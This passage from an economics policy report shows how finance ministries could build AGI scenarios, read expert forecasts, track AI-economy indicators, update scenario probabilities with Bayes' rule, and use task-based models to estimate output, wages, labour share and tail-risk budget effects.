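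More scenarios can cover more variables. *Advanced AI Futures* (Wolf, 2025) describes five that the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, built from two variables: the pace of AI progress, and whether a few actors or many control development. A finance ministry might well care about how concentrated control is, since this affects where profits arise and which country can tax them. But the ministry has to calculate output, tax and debt for every extra scenario, and a small office may manage only three or four. With three, readers tend to treat the middle one as the forecast, even when told not to in the introduction.

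A ministry deciding how much to spend on preparation will soon need probabilities for the scenarios, even though nobody knows them and a meeting can spend all its time arguing about them. Korinek's floor of 10 per cent for each scenario is some help, but it would have allowed AGI within five years a probability of anywhere from 11 per cent to nearly 80. It is sensible to work through the consequences of each scenario first and estimate the odds afterwards, so that doubts about likelihood do not stop anyone from calculating the consequences.

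### Three designs compared

| | Korinek, 2023 | IMF exercise, 2025 | Karger and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Business as usual; AGI in 20 years; AGI in five years | Baseline diffusion; runaway diffusion | Slow, moderate and rapid progress |
| What varies | Whether and when AGI arrives | Speed of diffusion, along with regulation and market conditions | AI capability at the end of 2030 |
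| Robots | Implied, since AI comes to do all work tasks | Included in both | Included in all three, at different levels |
| Horizon | 2028 and 2043 for the AGI cases | Five years | 2030 and 2050 |
| Probabilities | Above 10 per cent each | None | Every respondent gives a set |
| What it can reveal | Whether a policy framework would survive an early or a late arrival | Where institutions and rules would slow or speed up the effects | How far experts disagree about AI, and how far about the economy |
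| What it cannot reveal | How much slow adoption would soften the blow | What happens if AI progress is slower | Which diffusion path or policy each forecast rests on |

Korinek's scenarios cover the most useful range for a finance ministry because they include the future that official baselines already assume. But they are also the vaguest about what officials would observe as each one unfolds. Officials could use the feats in the survey's scenarios as signs to watch for, and could split each AGI scenario in two using the IMF's distinction between slow and runaway diffusion.

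### What economists expect if AI advances rapidly

The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the US public. The survey took about eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, of whom about 3 per cent finished the survey. The economists who finished were younger than those invited and more likely to be European, so the researchers reweighted their answers by experience and region. Only two came from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, that the researchers also tried to recruit. The results are therefore a careful record of the views of a self-selected group of working economists.

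On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 per cent, the moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13 per cent and the public gave it 18 per cent. People who work on AI were only slightly more optimistic about capability than the economists, giving moderate or rapid progress a combined 62 per cent, compared with the economists' 61 per cent.

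Without assuming any particular pace of AI progress, the median economist expected growth of 2.5 per cent a year, both to 2030 and in the late 2040s. Under rapid progress, the median economist expected growth of 3.3 per cent and then 3.5 per cent, and expected labour force participation to fall from 62.6 per cent in 2025 to 59.1 per cent in 2030 and 55 per cent in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes about half of that decline, or 10 million jobs, to AI, and notes that CBO projects participation of about 62.2 per cent in 2050.

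Growth of 3.5 per cent a year would be a very good result for the United States, but the country has grown that fast before, in the decade to 2001. No group's median forecast came near the explosive growth some economists have discussed. AI experts gave the highest median forecast, 5.3 per cent a year in the late 2040s if progress is rapid.

The economists were also very uncertain. Their typical 80 per cent range was 1 to 7 per cent for annual growth in the late 2040s, given rapid progress, and 45.5 to 61 per cent for labour force participation in 2050. At the bottom of the participation range, fewer than half of people over 16 would be working or looking for work, and a budget office that planned only for the median would not have considered that outcome.

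These forecasts may lean towards historical patterns. The survey screen displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues accept that this may have anchored the answers. Opinion may also have shifted since the survey. In February 2026, a separate expert panel answered a shorter version, and its median economist gave the rapid scenario 20 per cent, against a median of 10 per cent in the main survey. This is weak evidence of a trend because the two panels were recruited differently. Their economic forecasts were very similar.

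### Why one level of AI needs several economic outcomes

Economists might disagree about the future economy because they expect different levels of AI or because they expect different effects from the same level. Cunningham (2025) argued that the disagreement was mostly about the level of AI. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of their spread.

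They first turned each economist's low, middle and high forecasts into two full probability distributions, one for the rapid scenario and one overall. They used these and the economist's probability of rapid progress to calculate the implied distribution for slow and moderate progress combined. They then pooled the distributions across all economists and divided the total variance into four parts.

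| Source of variance, per cent of total | Growth to 2030 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the economy, at a given level of AI | 78.7 | 56.7 |
| Disagreement between economists about the economy, at a given level of AI | 16.1 | 39.7 |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the level of AI | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Disagreement between economists about the level of AI | 0.3 | 0.2 |

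Most of the variance comes from the typical economist's own uncertainty. The rest comes from disagreement among economists, nearly all of it about the economic effects of capable AI.

The middle half of economists gave rapid progress a probability between about 7 and 20 per cent. They thought it would add about one percentage point to growth by 2030, so on a rough calculation, moving from 7 to 20 per cent changes expected growth by only about 0.13 points. Their forecasts of growth under rapid progress varied much more, from 2.9 to 4.5 per cent across the middle half, a gap of 1.6 points.

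The same arithmetic shows that the result depends on who answers. For people who expect AGI to bring growth of 15 per cent a year, its probability matters a great deal, and their disagreements could easily be mainly about AI. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10 per cent in the pooled distributions, which excludes outcomes that an AGI stress test is meant to cover.

The scenario wording may also have pushed the result in this direction. Because each scenario mixes cognitive skills with robotics, two economists could choose the same label while picturing different machines, and the method would count their difference as economic. Karger and colleagues think this effect was small, judging by the written explanations. For 2050, respondents also had to guess how AI would develop in the two decades after the scenarios end in 2030, and the method would count disagreement about that as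 economic too.

Even with a generous allowance for these problems, an official body that models rapid AI progress with a single economic outcome would leave out most of what economists are unsure about. Uncertainty is also greater under rapid progress, where the stakes are higher. The standard deviation of growth to 2030 is 2.0 points, compared with 1.4 points under slow or moderate progress. An office with time for four scenarios could therefore give slow progress one economic outcome and rapid progress three. The first rapid-progress scenario would have growth near the economists' median of 3.5 per cent, the second would have weak growth and a sharp fall in participation, and the third would have growth of 7 per cent or more and a falling labour share.

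The survey's published ranges cover growth and participation separately, so the low end of one need not go with the low end of the other. The office needs a model to combine growth and participation consistently in each outcome.

### Which indicators to watch

In 2023 Korinek recommended four kinds of indicator. Technological benchmarks measure how well AI performs work tasks. Investment in research, talent and chips shows how much of society's resources AI development is absorbing. Adoption data show whether firms are using AI, and productivity and labour market statistics show whether the wider economy is changing. The signs tend to appear in that order, so the figures most closely tied to tax revenue come last.

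*Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2026), a presentation at the Bank of England, lists the early symptoms of a take-off as large flows of money, chips, talent and energy into AI, and rapid advances in capability. Later symptoms are rapid scientific progress outside AI, a fall in the value of cognitive work relative to other work, and finally fast economic growth. Many of the early symptoms are already visible, but they would also appear in an investment boom that ended in disappointment.

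The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey forecast several indicators under each scenario, so the indicators can be compared. These are their median forecasts for the United States in 2030, with growth rates averaged over the preceding five years.

| Indicator, per cent | Recent value | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of electricity use | 1.0 (2024) | 2.3 | 4.9 | 7.4 |
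| Share of work hours in which people use generative AI | 3.4 (2024) | 8.0 | 12.9 | 24.2 |
| Growth in output per hour, a year | 1.9 (2025) | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Growth in real GDP, a year | 2.4 (2025) | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Labour share, non-farm businesses | 55.5 (2025) | 55.0 | 54.0 | 52.0 |
| Unemployment rate | No figure | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

Unemployment gets the most public attention but is nearly useless for telling these scenarios apart. The forecasts differ by only one percentage point, less than an ordinary recession can add. By contrast, AI's shares of electricity use and working hours are about three times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. The labour share (wages, salaries and benefits as a share of business output) matters more for the budget, but a three-point fall over five years would be hard to distinguish from normal movement until late in the period.

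At the Partnership on AI workshop, some groups proposed trigger points, similar to Anthropic's unemployment thresholds, that would automatically expand unemployment insurance. Others objected that governments have historically built such policies only after a crisis forced them to. If they are right, an indicator may at least help officials have a draft law ready when the crisis comes.

### Measuring the AI economy separately

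National accounts were not designed to show AI as a whole. Spending on it is spread across cloud computing, software, professional services and other industries, and much of it is an input to other products, so it is not counted separately in GDP. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) explain in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* that for such activities, national accountants sometimes build "satellite accounts", which analyse parts of the economy that cut across the standard industries.

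In *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada working paper, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) go further and imagine that all US data centres and AI laboratories are on an island. The island sells AI services to everyone else, invests in its own models, and buys in electricity and human labour. Its GDP is what it produces minus what it buys in.

To estimate this, they start from data centres' electricity use and convert it into hours of work by each type of chip. Multiplying by the hourly rental price of the chips gives spending on computing: $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. There is little data on how companies divide this between running models for users and developing new ones, so they assume an equal split. They then add a mark-up for the companies that sell AI services and subtract the inputs. For 2025, in billions of dollars:

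110 (model development) + 164 (AI services) − 12 (electricity) − 11 (labour) ≈ 251

The labour figure includes less than half a billion dollars for data-centre staff. The total is similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines and less than 1 per cent of US GDP.

In current dollars, the island's GDP grew by about 145 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025. Adjusted for quality, its real GDP grew by about 2,600 per cent in each of those years. The difference is large because the price of AI output at a fixed benchmark score fell by about 97 per cent a year. After allowing for the longer answers that newer models give, the fall was 94 per cent, which means a dollar bought about 16 times as much as it had a year earlier.

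The 2,600 per cent is the less useful figure for a finance ministry because it equates a gain on a benchmark with a gain in economic value, a link that Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge is uncertain. People use powerful models for simple tasks, and many tasks bring little benefit however well AI does them. As an upper bound, Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US growth would have been about 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all of the measured improvement had passed into final output. The economists' productivity forecasts and the official statistics both suggest a far smaller effect.

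Spending in current dollars and the amount of computing, which roughly tripled each year, rest on fewer assumptions. They would also give adequate warning. If the island's GDP kept growing by 145 per cent a year, it would reach about $1.5 trillion in 2027 and $3.7 trillion in 2028, large enough to show up in any economic statistics.

Korinek and McKelvey also suggest watching the prices of AI services. At present, these services mainly compete with older AI services, and their prices collapse. If AI became a close substitute for workers, its prices would be compared with wages and might fall more slowly or even rise. The extra capacity could then start to appear in ordinary GDP, perhaps abruptly. They want statisticians to start work now because changes to the national accounts take so long. It took decades for the accounts to count research and development as investment.

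### Updating the odds when an indicator arrives

The expert teams that Korinek wanted could use Bayes' rule to revise the scenarios' probabilities consistently. They would multiply each scenario's current probability by the chance of seeing the new evidence if that scenario were true. They would then divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the new probabilities add up to 100 per cent.

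Suppose a budget office starts from the economists' averages in the survey and watches for a single event, AI becoming able to do almost all five-day freelance software jobs cheaply and reliably by the end of 2027. Before then, the office's experts write down how likely the event would be on each path. The probabilities in the third column are invented.

| Scenario | Probability before | Chance of the event in this scenario | Product | Probability after |
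|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 10% | 3.9% | 10% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 50% | 23.7% | 59% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 90% | 12.6% | 31% |
| Total | 100% | | 40.2% | 100% |

If the event happens, the probability of rapid progress more than doubles, to 31 per cent. If it does not, the probabilities become 58 per cent for slow, 40 per cent for moderate and 2 per cent for rapid progress. Writing the chances down in advance stops the experts from deciding afterwards that they had expected the result.

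The change in probability can affect a decision. A preparation that costs £5 billion and saves £20 billion under rapid progress breaks even if the probability of rapid progress is 25 per cent, so its expected savings would exceed its cost only after the event.

Suppose productivity growth in 2027 is ordinary. The experts thought this likely in every scenario because adoption takes time: they gave it a probability of 95 per cent under slow progress, 90 per cent under moderate and 80 per cent under rapid. The probability of rapid progress therefore falls only from 31 to 29 per cent. Ordinary productivity growth in the early years is thus weak evidence against rapid AI progress. Fast growth in the AI economy is likewise weak evidence for rapid progress, because spending on AI could grow quickly for a few years in any of the scenarios.

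The main practical danger is counting the same evidence twice. Benchmark scores tend to rise together when a strong new model comes out, so a team that treated five of them as independent evidence would become far too confident. The team also needs separate probabilities for the economic outcomes that could follow from each level of AI capability. It would have to update those using data on adoption, wages and the labour share, which arrive later and are harder to interpret.

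## Working out output, wages and the labour share

A budget office cannot use an AI scenario until someone converts it into paths for GDP, wages and jobs. Most economists who have tried this use a task-based model, in which output comes from many tasks and either a worker or a machine does each one. The method suits AI because economists can enter the scenario directly, as assumptions about which tasks machines can do and at what cost. Published results range from a gain of under 1 per cent over ten years to growth of 18 per cent a year, and a few assumptions account for most of the difference.

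### Tasks, costs and bottlenecks

The model starts with a list of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or laying a pipe, and the share of total spending that goes on each. Firms assign each task to a worker or a machine, whichever costs less. As AI improves, firms shift some tasks from workers to machines, and output becomes cheaper to produce.

How much the whole economy gains depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task can replace another. If σ is above one, spending shifts towards the tasks that have become cheap, which come to dominate the economy. If σ is below one, each task depends on the others. A hospital whose paperwork becomes free still needs nurses, so it spends more of its budget on nursing, and the number of nurses limits how many patients it can treat.

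A simple economy with a fixed amount of one all-purpose input shows the size of the effect. Suppose AI takes over a share s of tasks and cuts their cost to a fraction c of what it was. Output, as a multiple of its old level, is then:

output = [(1 − s) + s × c^(1 − σ)]^(−1/(1 − σ))

If AI does 10 per cent of tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, this becomes 1 / (0.9 + 0.1 × √c)². If the cost of those tasks halves, √c is about 0.71, the term in brackets is 0.97 and output rises by 6 per cent. The table compares this with the results for higher elasticities.

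| Cost of the AI tasks falls to | Rise in output, σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| A hundredth | 21% | 58% | 990% |
| Zero | 23% | No limit | No limit |

The elasticity hardly matters when the saving is modest, but it matters more than anything else when the saving is huge. At 0.5, even free AI raises output by only 23 per cent, because people still have to do the other 90 per cent of tasks. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, argues that the tasks that improve least are a bottleneck on total output, so AI that excels at only a few tasks adds little. The bottleneck would ease if AI could do more of the tasks. By the same formula, output would quadruple if AI did half of all tasks for free, and rise a hundredfold if it did 90 per cent of them.

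The evidence on σ is thin, given its importance. Korinek and colleagues also choose 0.5 in their Anthropic Institute paper, which uses a fuller version of this model. They trace the value to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and note that other estimates fall both below and above one. Firms can probably substitute more when they have decades to reorganise, so a value that suits 2030 may be too low for 2050.

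### Why wages can rise and then collapse

The example has only one input, so it cannot show how workers and the owners of machines divide the gains. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) separates labour from capital. The wage projections in Korinek's 2023 article come from this model.

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing power a machine needs to do them. The tasks are very small: teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, answering a question and reading the expressions on students' faces. At any time, both people and machines can do the tasks below a certain threshold of complexity, and only people can do those above it. The threshold rises exponentially, as computing power has done. Machines will one day do every task only if human tasks have a maximum complexity. Whether they do is the question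 Korinek raised in 2023.

Automation pushes wages up by raising productivity, which makes the remaining human work more valuable, and pushes them down by moving displaced workers into a shrinking set of tasks, which makes their labour less scarce. The table applies Korinek and Suh's production formula to an invented economy with one unit of labour, four units of capital and σ of 0.5. The last column repeats the wage calculation with nine units of capital.

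| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour share | Wage with more capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 90% | 2.5 |
| 55% | 3.6 | 2.6 | 73% | 3.6 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% | 4.3 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% | 3.2 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% | 1.0 |

With four units of capital and one of labour, the wage peaks when machines do about 55 per cent of tasks and has lost all its scarcity value at 80 per cent. By then, so little exclusively human work is left that some people have to do tasks machines can also do, and nobody will pay them more than a machine costs. The 80 per cent threshold is capital divided by the sum of capital and labour, whatever the value of σ.

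Wages can fall suddenly. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital and an elasticity of 0.2, wages climb steeply until machines do about 80 per cent of tasks, then drop by about 85 per cent. A forecaster who extrapolated from wages just before the drop would have predicted a further rise.

The last column shows why Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. More machines make workers scarce again, so an economy that invests quickly can keep wages high at a level of automation that would otherwise make them collapse. But once machines can do everything, the wage no longer depends on the amount of capital.

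Korinek and Suh then simulate four cases, with households that choose how much to save. At the start, machines do 61 per cent of tasks and workers receive 66 per cent of income. In the business-as-usual case, machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages both grow by about 2 per cent a year. Wages collapse in both AGI cases, before the end of the 20-year transition in one and about three years into the five-year transition in the other. In the fourth case, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse too, but start to recover around year nine, when enough capital has built up.

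With these parameter values, the collapse leaves wages about 64 per cent below their starting level. In the two AGI cases, wages stay there while output grows by 18 per cent a year, so workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

If some harder tasks always remain, wages can keep growing even when automation is fast. With the same parameters, faster automation raises long-run wage growth until machines take over about 9 per cent of the remaining tasks a year. Above that rate, faster automation slows wage growth, and wages collapse only if the rate exceeds 18 per cent.

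The growth rate of 18 per cent under AGI comes from a short formula:

long-run growth = (output per unit of capital − impatience − depreciation) / aversion to uneven consumption

The growth rate is (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.18, or 18 per cent a year. The most important input is 0.5, which means that machines in a fully automated economy produce half their own value each year. If they produced 30 per cent instead, with the other inputs unchanged, growth would be 8 per cent. Nobody has observed an economy in which robots and data centres do all the work, so the 18 per cent is an illustration and should not go into a budget projection without a range around it.

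This growth does not require faster scientific progress, because it comes entirely from machines that help to build more machines. In a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly raise growth and lower the labour share. They find this result robust, but whether wages rise or fall depends on returns to scale, natural resources and the kind of technology people invent.

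Scarce natural resources can make the outcome for workers much worse. When Korinek and Suh give scarce minerals a 10 per cent share of income in the business-as-usual case, wages peak after about ten years and labour loses its scarcity after 25, even though some tasks always remain for people. Society could choose to keep some jobs for people, which would support wages. Korinek and Suh mention priests and judges, and Korinek told the Bank of England that work involving human connection, sport, the arts and the oversight of AI might also last. Whether there would be enough such jobs depends on what people will want to buy, which the model cannot predict.

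### From AI paths to figures for 2030

The Anthropic Institute paper applies the task-based approach to the United States over a much shorter period. Korinek and colleagues divide workers into two groups. The cognitive group, 62 per cent of the workforce, covers management, professional, sales and office jobs. AI directly affects only this group's tasks, and all other workers, from electricians to cleaners, feel the effects indirectly.

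Each scenario consists of five assumptions about AI and two about how hard it is for displaced workers to find new jobs. The savings in the third row are the paper's productivity gains converted into cost reductions.

| Assumption for the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all workers' tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
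| Cost saving where AI is used | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| AI use that replaces the worker instead of assisting | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of searching for a job in the other group (own group = 1) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Share of their staff shortage that growing occupations advertise each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of human work done with AI, which is 4, 12 or 30 per cent. The starting point in mid-2026 is 1.4 per cent. Korinek and colleagues use data on what people do with Anthropic's model Claude to estimate that AI affects 14 per cent of work. They estimate that people use AI for a tenth of that work, a judgement based on a Census Bureau survey. In late 2025, 18 per cent of firms used AI, but usually for few tasks and only some of the time. AI's share of work would have to multiply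 by about 2.4 every year to reach the extreme scenario, and grow by about 35 per cent a year to reach the modest one.

The simulation runs month by month. Firms give each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper, and the price of capital adjusts until supply meets demand. This determines output, the labour share and the number of cognitive workers that firms want. Employment takes time to reach that number, because cognitive wages close only half the gap to their market-clearing level in a year. Firms lay off the workers they do not want at the going wage, who then compete for the jobs on offer, mostly in occupations that are new to them.

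| United States at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
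| Total labour income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, growth would be 2 per cent and unemployment 3.8 per cent. The median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected growth of 3.3 per cent under rapid AI progress, which falls between the modest and substantial scenarios.

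A budget office can reproduce the model's labour share almost exactly with a simple calculation. When a machine takes over a task, the whole wage bill for that task moves to capital, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 per cent of human work and replaces the worker in 90 per cent of those cases, so 27 per cent of the wage bill moves to capital. Reducing a labour share of 60 per cent by 27 per cent leaves 44 per cent, while the full model gives 45. The same calculation, after allowing for new tasks, gives 56 per cent for the substantial scenario and 59.4 for the modest one. In all three scenarios, the fall in the labour share comes almost entirely from the amount of human work AI takes over outright.

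In the substantial scenario, AI raises total factor productivity by about 3 per cent. This is roughly the product of labour's 60 per cent share of income, the 12 per cent of work done with AI and a gain of 45 per cent, measured in logarithms. GDP rises by much more than 3 per cent because higher returns attract investment, which leaves the capital stock 14 per cent larger than it would be without AI. In all three scenarios, the extra capital contributes more to GDP than the gain in efficiency.

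In the extreme case, workers as a whole earn almost the same as they would have without AI, and capital owners receive nearly all of the extra income. A tax system that relied only on wages would therefore collect almost no extra revenue. Total wages in cognitive occupations fall by 31 per cent, while those in the rest of the economy rise by nearly the same amount. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring cognitive workers' lost income would cost about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined.

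Average wages rise in the Anthropic Institute scenarios but collapse in Korinek and Suh's AGI cases, mainly because the Anthropic Institute scenarios stop well short of AGI. Even in the extreme scenario, people do about half of today's cognitive work and all physical work in 2030. An institution that used that scenario as its worst case for AGI would be testing itself against an early stage of the transition.

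Korinek and colleagues also ran the model on the public's expectations, taken from a survey of 10,980 US adults in August 2026. The median respondent's answers implied GDP 8.6 per cent above the path without AI, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of responses implied gains of 3 to 19 per cent. About 30 per cent of respondents expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suited it.

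### How firm the 2030 figures are

Every scenario makes the same assumption about how readily investors supply capital, and this assumption has a large effect on wages and jobs. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock rises by 3 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in its rental price. This response is half of a published long-run estimate, but more than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They justify it by arguing that AI computing attracts finance from all over the world and takes only a year or two to build. In the extreme scenario, average wages would be 9 per cent lower than without AI if the response were 1 per cent, and 30 per cent higher if investors supplied unlimited capital at an unchanged return.

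Workers do worst when AI replaces many of them but saves little money, which Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so" technology. Korinek and colleagues give an example that combines the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's disruption and scarce capital. GDP rises by 7 per cent, yet total labour income falls, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 per cent of the GDP gain. This would be a good scenario for a finance ministry to test, because growth would look healthy even though little of the gain would remain after compensating the losers.

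The second setting is the speed at which cognitive wages fall. If these wages adjusted at once in the extreme scenario, they would end up 42 per cent lower than without AI, but overall unemployment would be only 3.1 per cent. If they adjusted very slowly, they would be 3 per cent higher than without AI, and unemployment would exceed 15 per cent. Korinek and colleagues admit that economists do not agree on the right speed. A ministry would need both versions, since a wage cut reduces income tax while a lay-off also raises benefit spending.

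Several omissions make the scenarios milder than a stress test should be. They exclude rapid progress in robotics, and this is the main reason the paper stops at 2030. Capable robots could wipe out the 34 per cent wage gain outside cognitive work, because that gain depends on manual jobs not being automated. The scenarios also leave out financial crises, ordinary recessions and the further job losses that follow when displaced workers cut their spending. They assume that displaced cognitive workers who find jobs in another occupation immediately earn the same as everyone else there, although Korinek and colleagues cite evidence that displaced workers typically take pay cuts of 10 to 20 per cent.

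Anthropic's commercial interest could bias the paper towards large effects on GDP, which make AI look valuable, or towards small job losses, which make it more welcome. The research team used the company's data on Claude to help set the starting level of AI use and the range for automation, and used Claude as a research and writing assistant. The paper states that its views are the authors' and not necessarily Anthropic's. It sets out every equation and parameter, and anyone can change the assumptions in an online tool, so a sceptical finance ministry can check the arithmetic and substitute its own figures. It should test the 2030 inputs above all, because they are assumptions that no data can yet confirm.

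### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so low

The best-known low estimate comes from the same kind of model. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the productivity gain equals the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. He estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. According to MIT Sloan, he assumes that AI can profitably do only about 5 per cent of tasks within the decade, and his estimate implies a GDP gain of about 1 per cent, much the same as the AI boost in CBO's baseline.

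Acemoglu's estimate is low because of the two numbers he multiplies, not because he multiplies them. Multiplying corresponds to an elasticity of one, so in the example with 10 per cent of tasks it overstates the gain from very cheap AI, giving 58 per cent when the true figure at an elasticity of 0.5 is 21 per cent. The table compares Acemoglu's two numbers with the Anthropic Institute's, which are converted to a share of all spending. The 13 per cent is the saving implied by Acemoglu's other two figures.

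| | Acemoglu | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on tasks done with AI, share of total | 5% | 2.4% | 7.2% | 18% |
| Average cost saving on those tasks | 13% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Gain in total factor productivity | 0.66% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Period | Ten years | To 2030 | To 2030 | To 2030 |

In Acemoglu's estimate, AI does about twice as much of the economy's work as in the modest scenario but saves half as much on each task, so the total gain is nearly the same. In the extreme scenario, AI does over three times as much work as in his estimate and saves about four times as much on each task. Anyone who defends the extreme scenario has to explain both why AI will spread so widely and why it will be much more useful on each task.

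Acemoglu expects AI to do few tasks because he thinks it will struggle where success is hard to measure. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives the examples of diagnosing a cough and teaching a class of teenagers. Acemoglu argues that AI can only imitate what people do on average in such work. Korinek treats difficulty as a continuous scale and expects AI to keep managing harder tasks.

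In Korinek and colleagues' starting figures, the tasks AI already affects account for about 8 per cent of all spending, above Acemoglu's 5 per cent for the whole decade. But actual use comes to less than 1 per cent of spending, because people still do most of that work without AI. Acemoglu's ceiling on AI's capabilities now looks too low, but his total could still prove right if adoption stays slow.

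AI Frontiers describes the gap between Acemoglu and Korinek as 25-fold, dividing growth of 18 per cent by a productivity gain of 0.71 per cent. This understates the disagreement, because the smaller figure is a total for ten years and the larger one is an annual rate. Ten years of growth at 18 per cent would make the economy more than five times as large. The larger figure is also for a world in which machines do all work, while the smaller is for one in which AI does a twentieth of it. Between those extremes, the main question is how many tasks people will still have to do.

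Even Acemoglu's small estimates do not justify holding the labour share constant in a scenario. He predicts that AI will widen the gap between capital and labour income, though he thinks it is unlikely to increase inequality as much as earlier automation did.

### When growth could become explosive

In the models above, AI speeds up production but does little to speed up invention. Even in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, AI's help with research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 per cent by 2030. Research budgets grow with GDP, but ideas become harder to find as they accumulate. Korinek and colleagues use an estimate implying that doubling research effort raises the stock of ideas by about 27 per cent in the long run, and most of that increase takes decades.

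The result could be very different if better AI produced more AI researchers, who then improved AI further. Suppose, for simplicity, that each doubling of technology doubled the number of effective researchers. If doubling the researchers then more than doubled technology, each round would be larger than the last and growth would keep accelerating. If it raised technology by only 27 per cent, the process would fade. Explosive growth therefore needs either a field of research with much better returns than the economy as a whole or additional feedback.

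*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models both possibilities. Progress in one field of research can help others, as better software helps chip designers and better chips help software developers. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* expresses this condition as a requirement that each dollar spent on running AI ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

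Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which software research is fully automated along with 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors. Output becomes infinite within six years. No real economy could produce infinite output, so the result means only that growth would accelerate until something outside the model, such as a shortage of energy or materials, stopped it.

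Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. This is consistent with the formula for the simple economy, in which the limit on output rises from 1.2 to 100 times its old level as the automated share goes from 10 to 90 per cent. Benjamin Jones's argument is strongest when AI remains unable to do some important tasks for a long time. In drug development, for instance, AI might propose thousands of molecules in a day, but a clinical trial would still take years.

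Some research is also hard to speed up by adding researchers. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions the usual way of predicting an explosion, which is to check whether algorithms have improved faster than the research effort behind them. Past growth in research teams may be a poor guide to what millions of AI researchers working at once could achieve, because an experiment often has to wait for the results of the one before.

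Korinek co-wrote both Davidson and colleagues' paper and the Anthropic Institute's. The two papers, published about four months apart, give opposite impressions of how much automated research matters because they differ in one assumption. In the Anthropic Institute model, the user sets AI's progress in advance, so new ideas do not make AI better. A budget office can still represent self-improving AI in that model by entering a steeper path for the cost savings and the number of tasks AI can do, but it has to choose how steep to make the path.

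## How a tail-risk budget analysis differs from a baseline projection

If a budget office fed paths for output, wages and jobs under AGI into its usual forecasting system, it would get a baseline projection with unusual numbers. The projection would show where debt would end up if tax and spending policy carried on as before. Gale and Auerbach (2026) value baseline projections because they show where the budget is heading if Congress does almost nothing for ten years, but that would be an odd assumption if AGI arrived.

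A tail risk is an outcome that looks unlikely but is so large that it matters for decisions today. Economists use a baseline projection to estimate the most likely outcome under current policy. They use a tail-risk analysis to work out what would break, how badly, and what the government could do beforehand. Many of the same models work for both, but a tail-risk analysis varies more of the assumptions. A finance ministry uses a baseline to set a deficit target and a tail-risk analysis to write contingency plans. The analysis might show that income tax receipts could drop within three years, or that the benefits system cannot reach people who have never had a job.

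### Letting more things change

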